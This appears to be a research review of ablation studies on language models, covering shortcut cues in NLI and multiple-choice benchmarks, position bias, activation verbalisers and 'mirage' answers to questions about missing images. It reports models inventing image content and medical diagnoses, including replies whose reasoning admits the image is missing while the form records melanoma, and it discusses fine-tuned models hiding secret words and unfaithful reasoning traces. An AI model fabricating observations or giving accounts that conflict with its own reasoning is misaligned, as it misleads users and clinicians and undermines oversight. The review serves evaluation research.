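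Shortcuts in the data poorly predicted scores on the attentiveness test. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, DeBERTa-large scored 98.5% when trained on unrelated passages with the answer inserted at a random place. Yet the models trained on the real passages passed the test at least about 98% of the time.

GPT-3's score on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no worked examples in the prompt to 62.0% with three sets of them, while its ordinary accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark, since it would have seen the original pairs during training but not the random ones. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 without examples tended to answer "neutral" regardless of the input. It would then have switched to that label easily and earned a high score without relying much on the premise.

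Random pairs are also unusual inputs, because the people who wrote MNLI's hypotheses were looking at the premises and rarely produced unrelated pairs. When Elazar and colleagues added such pairs to the training data, T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The original score may therefore have been low partly because the model was unfamiliar with unrelated pairs.

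The method also assumes that a random swap makes the correct label neutral. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swaps per dataset by hand and found that the original prediction should change in 92% to 100% of them. On SNLI, however, neutral was the correct label only 70% of the time, because its sentences come from image captions and two captions about "a man" can easily contradict each other. They dropped SNLI for this reason, so their findings do not directly contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's, which come from SNLI and its offshoot.

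### When the baseline fails and the shortcut remains

A model can also pass the attentiveness test for a bad reason. If it only counts the words that two sentences share, it will change its answer for a random pair because that pair shares few words. A change proves that the output depends on the premise, but not that the model has understood it.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the same mistake in judging datasets. Researchers often treat a dataset as sound if a partial-input baseline scores close to chance on it. To show why this is unsafe, Feng and colleagues made three copies of each SNLI item, gave each copy a different one of the three possible labels, and replaced its premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence with three different labels, so its accuracy can't exceed one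 in three, but a model with the full input can score 100% by copying the label from the premise.

A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so they designed one that neither baseline can catch. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and only the combination gives away the label:

| Premise code word | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
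| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so it carries no information alone. A model that had learned this table would only be looking up a pair of letters, yet deleting either sentence from its input would reduce its accuracy to chance. A retained share of 0% therefore doesn't prove that a model compares the two sentences properly.

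The real SNLI has such patterns too. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the premise. With that noun, it solved 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had failed, which researchers would normally label "hard". For example, it could tell that "The young boy is crying" was a contradiction just from knowing that the premise's last noun was "camera", because children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

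### Memory, shortcut cues and stray context

If a model gives the same answer after the question is removed, a general prior is only one possible explanation. A model that picks the correct option on a published exam without seeing the question may have a reasonable idea of which answers tend to be true in that subject. It could also be recalling this item from its training text, responding to a shortcut cue such as correct options being longer than wrong ones, or inferring the question from the options.

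Different changes to the test separate these explanations. Using new questions on the same subject removes any benefit from memorising the old ones but leaves the prior intact. Making the options equally long removes the length cue. Changing the facts in the question so that a different option becomes correct tests whether the model can depart from its usual or memorised answer. If the model fails, this test does not show whether the prior or memorisation was responsible.

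An output can also fail in the opposite way, by depending on text that it should ignore. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this *contextual entrainment* in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They found that any token in the prompt becomes more probable as the next token, even a single random word such as "Promotion" placed before a question about the colour of mangoes. Such random words normally have a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and including them in the prompt could multiply it by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

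Extra context sometimes helps a model even when it doesn't contain the answer. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russian being the primary language in Russia, it ranked "Spanish" first. The added sentence shows that the answer should be the name of a language.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in a study of 26 models. For six of these, the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, they also measured how the effect changed answers to questions like "Which country is Tokyo in?" Average accuracy fell from 74.1% with the question alone to 55.9% after a true but irrelevant sentence, such as "Paris is part of France", and to 46.5% after a false one, such as "Tokyo is part of France". The true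 sentence is the fairer test, since a model given the false one might reasonably accept what the user said.

Instruction tuning reduced the average loss of accuracy by roughly 40% to 70%, depending on the model. Liu and Chu traced much of the effect to 2% to 4% of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Switching these heads off roughly halved the entrainment and lowered accuracy on questions without added context by an average of 2.3 points.

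Contextual entrainment complicates ablations because any text that replaces the input can make its own words more likely. Removing a passage may also change the answer simply because the model is no longer repeating a word from it, which is a second reason why a changed answer does not prove that the model used the passage as evidence.

### Tools that describe activations in words

The same reasoning applies to *activation verbalisers*, which researchers use to study what happens inside language models. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called *activations*. A verbaliser is a second language model that receives these numbers and describes them in words or answers questions about them. Researchers hope it will reveal something about the first model, the *target*, that the target's input does not already show. But the verbaliser has its own language prior and can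 write a plausible description from very little information.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) removed the activations and gave the verbaliser's underlying model the original text instead. On an established benchmark with questions such as what a country's currency is, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% with the text alone. This matched a trained verbaliser called LIT and was well above the 38% of another method, Patchscopes. Ministral 8B scored higher with the text alone than with either method.

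This result shows that the benchmark cannot establish whether a verbaliser reveals anything beyond the input. The verbaliser may still use the activations, which in normal use are its only source of information about the text. It could reconstruct the text from them and then answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed that this is feasible by training a separate model to recover the text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text matched LIT on most of the six categories.

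They then taught a target model invented facts about invented people, such as each person's favourite food, and asked verbalisers that had not learned them. LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser had learned the facts, so a faithful description of the target should not have contained them. But LIT gave the invented answers 12% to 45% of the time, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. With ten or fewer possible answers per attribute, some of these would be lucky guesses, especially for Patchscopes, which is marked correct if any of its many outputs is correct. The higher figures are still hard to explain by luck alone, at least for LIT, which gets only one attempt.

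*Natural language autoencoders* are a newer kind of verbaliser. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these descriptions are specific to the text. A judge model received either the matching description or the description of a closely related text with a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the matching description early in training, and about three to eleven times as probable after a few hundred updates.

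The descriptions therefore depend on the input, but it does not support most of their claims. For the four autoencoders Anthropic has released, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The description reflected the topic, someone's real name, and perhaps a trace of the spelling, but the rest was made up. Lek and colleagues checked claims only against the text, so a correct statement about the model's internal computation could also count as unsupported.

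A stricter test uses information that the text does not contain. Researchers have fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of twelve such models included the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. A verbaliser that only rewrites the text could not copy the word, but it might still guess it from the hints.

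In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also removed the hints. They ran the same neutral prompts through a fine-tuned model and its original version, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had the autoencoder describe the difference. It named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, often from tokens before the user's message. The text was identical in both runs, so the secret word could not have come from it.

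The autoencoder could still have a habit of using certain words, in which case those words would also appear in descriptions of models with other secrets. Most secret words rarely did, but with Qwen2.5 7B, "book" appeared in 40% of cases where it was not the secret. Even if "book" came up every time for the model hiding it, a mention would be only 2.5 times as likely when it was the secret as when it was not. After further training on activation differences, descriptions of held-out Qwen models named the right word 35.8% of the time on average, up from 9.2%, while mentions of the wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. A typical mention was then at least about 18 times as likely when the word was the secret.

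Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar check on word analogies. Adding the activations for "Greece" and "Baghdad" and subtracting those for "Athens" should give something close to "Iraq", but "Baghdad" alone might be enough to produce "Iraq". Across four models, descriptions of the combined activations named the target word 80% to 87% of the time. The rate was still 77% to 82% when the researchers kept only the analogies where the third word ("Baghdad" in this example) never produced the target on its own.

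Habitual wording caused more trouble when Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked for broader changes, such as fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Nearly every description opened with a label for genre and format, like "Blog-style article tone", and only some mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning. The AI agent tasked with identifying the change mistook the repeated labels for the main finding. The researchers recommend comparing descriptions across several fine-tuned models before interpreting any of them, which makes it easier to discount phrases that appear regardless of the model.

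## Answering test questions with part of the question missing

Exams are convenient for ablations because each question has a known answer and separable parts. In 2018, several groups of researchers hid the premises in natural language inference datasets and found that models could often still label the hypotheses correctly, although in principle the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label. Given the premise "A man plays a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is holding an instrument" is an entailment, "The man is asleep" is a contradiction, and "It is the man's birthday" is neutral because the premise leaves it open.

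### Hypotheses without premises

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets without showing it the premises. On six of them it beat the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. It reached 69% on SNLI, where the majority baseline is 34%, and about 55% on the more varied MNLI, where the baseline is 35%. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system given both sentences had scored 80.6%.

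Some words in SNLI's hypotheses predict the label because of how crowdworkers wrote them. The workers saw a photo caption and had to write one hypothesis for each label. Most captions describe someone doing something, so an easy way to contradict one is to write that the person is asleep. Hypotheses containing "sleeping" were labeled "contradiction" 88% of the time, and those containing "Nobody" 100% of the time. Words that add an unstated detail, such as "birthday" and "competition", were associated with "neutral".

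In another dataset the cue was bad grammar. Software had replaced single words in correct sentences, and the replacements that changed the meaning often broke the grammar too, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly accepted and 50 that it had correctly rejected, and found that 88% of the accepted ones were grammatical but only 20% of the rejected ones were.

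In the events dataset, by contrast, "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false with almost any premise, because experts are people and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues call the use of such knowledge "not strictly wrong" as language understanding, but a model that relies on it does not check whether the premise supports the hypothesis. They cite an older definition under which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. By that definition, a model that accepts "Paris is the capital of France" from memory has not found an entailment, even though the sentence is true.

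### Sentences without nouns

Poliak's network learned its cues from thousands of labelled examples. Large language models usually answer without such training, but the web text they learned from may have included the test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to distinguish learned cues from exposure to the test items by deleting all words of one type, such as nouns, from each item. "The judge told the reporter about the trial" then becomes "The told the about the". They compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset with fewer cues because people had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models.

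The table gives each model's retained share without nouns, in percent. RoBERTa is an older, smaller model that researchers trained on these tasks. The last two columns are for new items that none of the models had seen.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items without the usual cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
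| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

The models that answer directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo 3 models show. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI, but its figures come from only 400 items per dataset. The figures for Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 3 also lack the correction for a preferred label.

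That correction matters most when damaged text pushes a model towards a single label. Like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Muse Glimmer 30B shifted sharply towards one label, giving it to 96% of MNLI items with the nouns removed, compared with 63% with the nouns intact.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little sign that memorization explains the gap between the datasets. They asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill in a missing word from each item. At first it appeared to have memorized many items, but it could copy some of the missing words from elsewhere in the item. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it recovered 23% to 35% of them in the paired-sentence tasks, and did about as well on ANLI as on MNLI. A second measure, based on the probability of each item's rarest tokens, was high for OLMo 3 32B on two rounds of ANLI, probably because the model had already learned the Wikipedia passages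 behind them.

They also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of OLMo 3. It contained text from 71% to 72% of the premises in those two rounds of ANLI, but from only 21% of those in MNLI. If having read the text made a model robust, accuracy should have fallen less on ANLI than on MNLI, but it fell much more. Within each dataset, accuracy fell about as much on items whose premises turned up in the search as on the others. The search would have missed paraphrases, and only the companies can run it for most of the other models.

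The evidence for shortcut cues is more direct. A simple classifier that sees only the words of the hypothesis gets 54.3% on MNLI. When the researchers removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items this classifier gets right than on the rest. When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the model lost more on those items than on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 7B showed the same reversal. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not show this pattern consistently on MNLI, so the cause of their robustness there is less clear.

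To rule out memory, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style (168 items) or under instructions to avoid the best-known cues (148). The other 52 items pair sentences from different versions of the same article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

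All eight language models kept more of their score on the MNLI-style items. With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed in the seven models tested this way. Memory can't explain this, so the cues clearly help. But they may not explain all of it, because models still kept 37% to 57% of their score on the items without the usual cues, well above most of the ANLI figures. The new items are easier than ANLI, most had only one annotator, and the two styles also differ in length, so it remains uncertain how much the cues contribute.

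A model can also do well when text is missing because it knows the subject. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when they saw the question without the evidence passages. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always answering "yes", so the wording offered no obvious cue to exploit. The models probably used medical knowledge, which is a sound basis for an answer unless the test is meant to measure how well a model reads the passages.

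### Options without a question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran the equivalent ablation on multiple-choice tests by deleting the question and keeping the options. They tested four open models on three benchmarks, after a few worked examples in the same form. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama 2 70B, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag may be unusually easy to guess because people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so style alone can reveal the answer.

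They then tested several explanations, including memorization. For this test, they kept the question but made the options useless, for instance by using the correct answer for all four. A model that had memorized the correct letter could still give it, but the models beat the baseline only once, and only slightly. The test would not detect a model that remembered the answer's content but not its letter.

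In the next test, the models received the options one at a time and classified each as correct or incorrect. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and on the broader exam MMLU, they did worse with single options than with all four together. They must therefore have used relations between the options, such as one even number among three odd ones. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with single options, which suggests that they mainly evaluated each option on its own.

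Finally, they told the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing an option directly. In 43 cases on ARC, Llama 2 guessed a question that one of the options could answer and answered it with the correct option. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and no worked examples. They took 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam. All the models scored well above chance without the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing gives about 25%. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option changed accuracy by less than five points for the six models tested this way.

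Reasoning first significantly raised the models' accuracy in 25 of 36 settings when they saw the question, but in only 15 of 36 when they saw only the options. When GPT-5 Mini reasoned for longer about the options alone, its accuracy hardly improved. Reasoning therefore seems to help models use the question more than it helps them exploit the options. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, but a clear gap appeared when they reasoned first. A direct answer to a hard question may therefore depend more on the options than a reasoned answer does.

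Researchers can also remove the options and keep the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, did this with 14 models on medical exams and used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to grade the free-text answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses account for only about 6 of those 31 points, because a model that knows the answer to 76.4% of four-option questions and guesses the rest would score 82.3%. The remaining drop can come from models recognising answers they would not have produced, and from questions that have several acceptable answers until the options narrow them down.

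The same study asked models to reconstruct each question from its options. The strongest models succeeded for one question in four, through memory, inference or both. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so remembering the questions is unlikely to explain most of their scores.

### Shortcut or sound inference

Researchers have usually treated success without the question as a flaw in the benchmark, the model or both. The 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues disputes this. They read 180 reasoning traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, all written with only ARC's options in view, and sorted the strategies into five types:

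- recalling facts about an option
- ruling out options that are false in themselves, such as rabbits eating mice
- noticing a pattern, for instance that three of the options are non-renewable resources
- guessing the original question
- using a superficial cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

Only the last of these strategies bypasses the knowledge and reasoning that an exam should test. Students who know part of the material also use the other four. On ARC, traces with superficial cues were less likely to end in the correct answer, but on MMLU no strategy predicted success or failure. When the model guessed at the question in its trace, the guess matched the original in meaning for 83% of correct answers on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% of incorrect answers.

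The large difference is expected if models often work out the question and then solve it. It could also arise if a model chose an option for some other reason and then made up a question to fit, because a question that fits the correct option is much more likely to match the original than one that fits a wrong option. Memorization could also produce this pattern, although none of the guessed questions reproduced the original word for word.

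How much these figures prove therefore depends on whether the traces show how the models reached their answers. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. First, the models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Second, GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time. Third, the researchers tested whether the traces left out planted cues by altering 42 questions, for example by repeating the correct option or replacing it with "banana". Each time, the model either changed its answer or mentioned the alteration.

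None of the checks proves that the model used the written strategy to reach its answer. A model that chose an option immediately and justified it afterwards would pass the first two, and the third covers only obvious changes. A model might also prefer options of a certain length or style without this ever appearing in a trace. Balepur and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee the traces are faithful and treat them as "soft evidence".

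Changing the options gives firmer evidence. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given the options without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, reasoning in its trace that it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers removed this cue by replacing the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle, so it had relied on the cue in its trace. This is a single example, but other researchers could repeat the test on a whole benchmark.

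The distinction also affects how to repair benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed exam questions, checks both whether models can answer without the question and how they do it. Models score slightly lower on the items it flags for shortcuts than on other items, but much higher on items they can answer from the options alone, whether or not they use a shortcut. Deleting every item that a model can answer without the question would therefore also remove many that are just easy for a model that knows the subject.

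### Preferred letters and positions

A bias towards a letter or position is easier to isolate than the strategies above because it does not depend on what the options contain. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU four times per model, with the correct answer always at A in the first run, then at B, C and D in the other three. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

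| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct, five examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

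A difference of 8.1 points means that, for at least 8 questions in 100, the position of the correct answer decides whether the model gets it right. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model fits that pattern, since its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B, but the trend is weak among the larger models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 has a smaller average difference than DeepSeek-V4 or GPT-5.2, and the 235-billion-parameter version does worse than the 8-billion one when it answers directly.

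Asking for step-by-step reasoning is a more reliable remedy. Without worked examples, it reduced the difference for six of the eight models, made no change for GPT-5.2, and slightly increased the difference for DeepSeek-V3.2. Worked examples can add bias, perhaps because some letters are the correct answer more often than others in those examples.

Step-by-step reasoning also works less well outside English. With it, Qwen3-32B's difference was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. Models that reason at length before answering did best, and Li and colleagues call them "nearly immune". DeepSeek-V3.2 showed less bias in its thinking mode.

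Models also favour certain positions for the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. For *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write questions on school subjects and news stories, and five models that accept images write questions about pictures. Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all of them used D too rarely. If a model puts 40% of the correct answers at B, another model can score 40% on that test by always choosing B.

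Without letters, the models put the correct answer first even more often, so the letters are not the main cause. Telling models to spread the answers evenly worked well for reasoning models and less well for small ones.

The preference begins to show before the model writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained a classifier on the network's activations at the end of the question, and it predicted the answer's position better than chance. They then altered those activations in Llama 3.2 3B while it wrote questions whose answers would otherwise have been at A. This moved the answer to B in up to 22% of cases, compared with 8% to 10% for random changes of the same size. Sometimes the whole question changed as well. For example, "What is the world's largest desert?", with the Sahara at A, became "What is the largest continent?", with Asia at B. The activations therefore influence the answer's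 position, but that position is also linked to the question's content.

### Puzzles with a missing example

An exam item without its question is an unusual input, so a subtler test removes only one necessary fact. Linguistics olympiad problems suit this test because they require no outside knowledge. Contestants get a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, work out the rules, and translate new sentences.

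Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, took 53 of these puzzles from the UK olympiad and deleted one example sentence from each. To find the sentence that mattered most, they defined a *Question Damage Score* for each example j:

D_Q(j) = number of questions that need at least one word found only in example j

A word from the examples counts as needed for a question if it also appears in the question or its official answer. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts, "hoti" ("is") appears in only one example, "samano tathāgato hoti" ("The philosopher is enlightened"). Without that sentence, a contestant can't answer two of the questions. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example with a score above zero.

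The score counts whole words, so it can overstate the damage. "Samano" also appears only in that sentence, but a contestant could work it out from the endings of other nouns and "samane" ("philosophers") in another example.

The researchers made one version of each puzzle without its highest-scoring example and another without a random one. They told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to use only the information in the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question they could not solve. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30. These counts fall to 0, 2 and 21 after excluding puzzles on which the model also abstained when nothing was missing. Of Claude's 21 abstentions, 10 followed random deletions and 11 followed targeted ones, so they had little to do with whether a necessary example was missing.

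Accuracy changed little when a puzzle's most important example was removed. GPT-5.4 went from 42.5% to 40.6%, Claude from 31.3% to 29.3% and Gemini from 73.0% to 66.2%. Only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. These averages are weak evidence that the models ignore the examples, because deleting one example usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions.

Majmudar and Filatova therefore looked at individual puzzles. They gave Gemini the original puzzle, its answers and the altered version, and asked whether the original answers still held. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini judged the altered version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original, and on 7 of those it scored higher. Some of these cases mean little, because Gemini scored zero on both versions of the Saisiyat puzzle, and on others the alteration may have affected only questions that it already got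 wrong. Gemini also attempted each version only once, so small gains could be chance.

Gemini answered every question in the Welsh and Swedish puzzles correctly both before and after the targeted deletion, and its Estonian score rose from 90% to 100%, so it must have correctly answered the questions with missing information too. It could have worked out some of the missing words from the remaining examples, but Welsh, Swedish and Estonian text is plentiful online, so it may well have known them already.

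Prior knowledge helps when there is nothing else to use. With every example deleted, the three models still scored 15% to 27%, more than a third of their scores on the complete puzzles. Gemini abstained on none of these puzzles, Claude on 4 and GPT-5.4 on 10. The instructions ruled out answers from prior knowledge, so even a correct translation was an error if the puzzle no longer contained the information to support it, though it would be as good as any other for someone who just wanted a Swedish sentence translated.

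## Describing and diagnosing images that were never supplied

A question about an image still reads normally when the image is missing, so a model cannot tell from the wording that anything is absent. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) studies what happens in this case and defines a *mirage* as an answer that describes a non-existent image without any sign of uncertainty. An ordinary hallucination adds a false detail to an image the model has received, whereas a mirage rests on the false premise that there is an image, even though the answer itself may still be correct.

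### Two hundred questions about nothing

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, and called the set Phantom-0. The categories include chest X-rays, retinal photographs, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. They sent each question without an image or a system prompt. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

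All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. University of Virginia course notes list rates from the paper's chart: 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. These figures may slightly overstate how often models invented images, because the judge did not check whether a reply described anything visual. A reply that only advised seeing a doctor would also count as a mirage.

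Many replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The question limited the answer to a type of tissue, and each model gave a typical example.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. For its GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI ran a similar test on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. With the images removed, its earlier model o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time, but GPT-5 did so only 9% of the time. GPT-5 did much worse on Phantom-0. OpenAI had switched on the model's reasoning and asked only about charts, and its prompts and grading may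 also have differed, so neither test gives a general mirage rate for GPT-5.

Consumer apps noticed the missing image more often than the same companies' APIs did, which Asadi and colleagues attribute to added safeguards. Typing "Number of attachments: 1" before the question raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels. Ordinary requests can also cause the problem. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reported that ChatGPT and Gemini generated new pictures when users asked them to restore a photo but attached nothing.

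### Diagnoses without a scan

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five image types, without supplying the images: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram, a pathology slide and a photo of a skin mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered them overall. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

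Each of these prompts began with "number of image attachments: 1", which imitates the information that software adds when a user attaches a file. The experiment therefore tests what happens when software reports an image and then loses it. Such a report gives some reason to assume that an image is present. The request for a "final diagnosis" also suggests that there is something to diagnose. Medical images are often published in textbooks and on websites because they show a disease, so a guess about a typical published image should lean towards disease, but that guess is much too alarming for someone who has photographed an ordinary mole.

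In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) added a description of the patient to almost the same prompt. Each description gave an age (32 or 65), a sex (male or female) and a racial label (white, Black or "brown"), making 12 combinations. For each of three image types, Vohra sent these 12 versions and one with no description to three models, 100 times per model, which gave 11,700 replies. The models had to fill in a form with fields for whether an image was present, the diagnosis and the reasoning, but could leave the diagnosis empty.

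They declined to diagnose in about 82% of cases, according to Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*. Behaviour varied greatly between models:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined, and never gave a diagnosis in more than about 6% of replies to any prompt.
- Claude Opus 4.7 always declined when the prompt had no patient description, and for 30 of the 36 combinations of patient and image type. But when a 65-year-old white man asked about a skin mole, it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies.
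- GPT-5.4 gave some diagnoses for all 36 combinations. It named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of replies about chest X-rays of young Black patients. When it diagnosed a brain MRI of an older woman, it named meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, 98% of the time.

Gemini's low rate contrasts with the earlier result for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer version may be better at noticing missing images, but Vohra's form also included a direct question about whether there was an image, which could have prompted the model to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness in GPT-5.4, which asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations and does worse when information may be missing. All three models Vohra tested were available by June 2026, so these rates may not hold for later releases.

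Vohra notes that melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. The experiment therefore can't distinguish stereotyping from reasonable use of disease statistics. However, those statistics don't justify diagnosing melanoma in nearly every reply. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma, and age and race do not raise the odds nearly enough to make it the most likely diagnosis for a mole nobody has examined.

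In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered a diagnosis in the form. Someone reading only the reasoning would count these as refusals, while hospital software that copied the diagnosis field would record a suspected cancer. The image-presence field could not be used to catch these errors, because Claude marked it "true" in all 100 replies, including the six without a diagnosis.

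Changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" in the prompt eliminated Claude's melanoma diagnoses, so an auditor who tried only "lesion" would have missed them. The same change had little effect on GPT-5.4. When the patient was an older "brown" woman, it diagnosed seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, in 62% of replies with "mole" and 65% with "lesion".

### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. They kept the prompts the same, including instructions to use the image. They defined the *mirage score* as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. The score averaged 70% to 80% for each model and 60% to 99% for each benchmark, with medical benchmarks generally at the top of the range.

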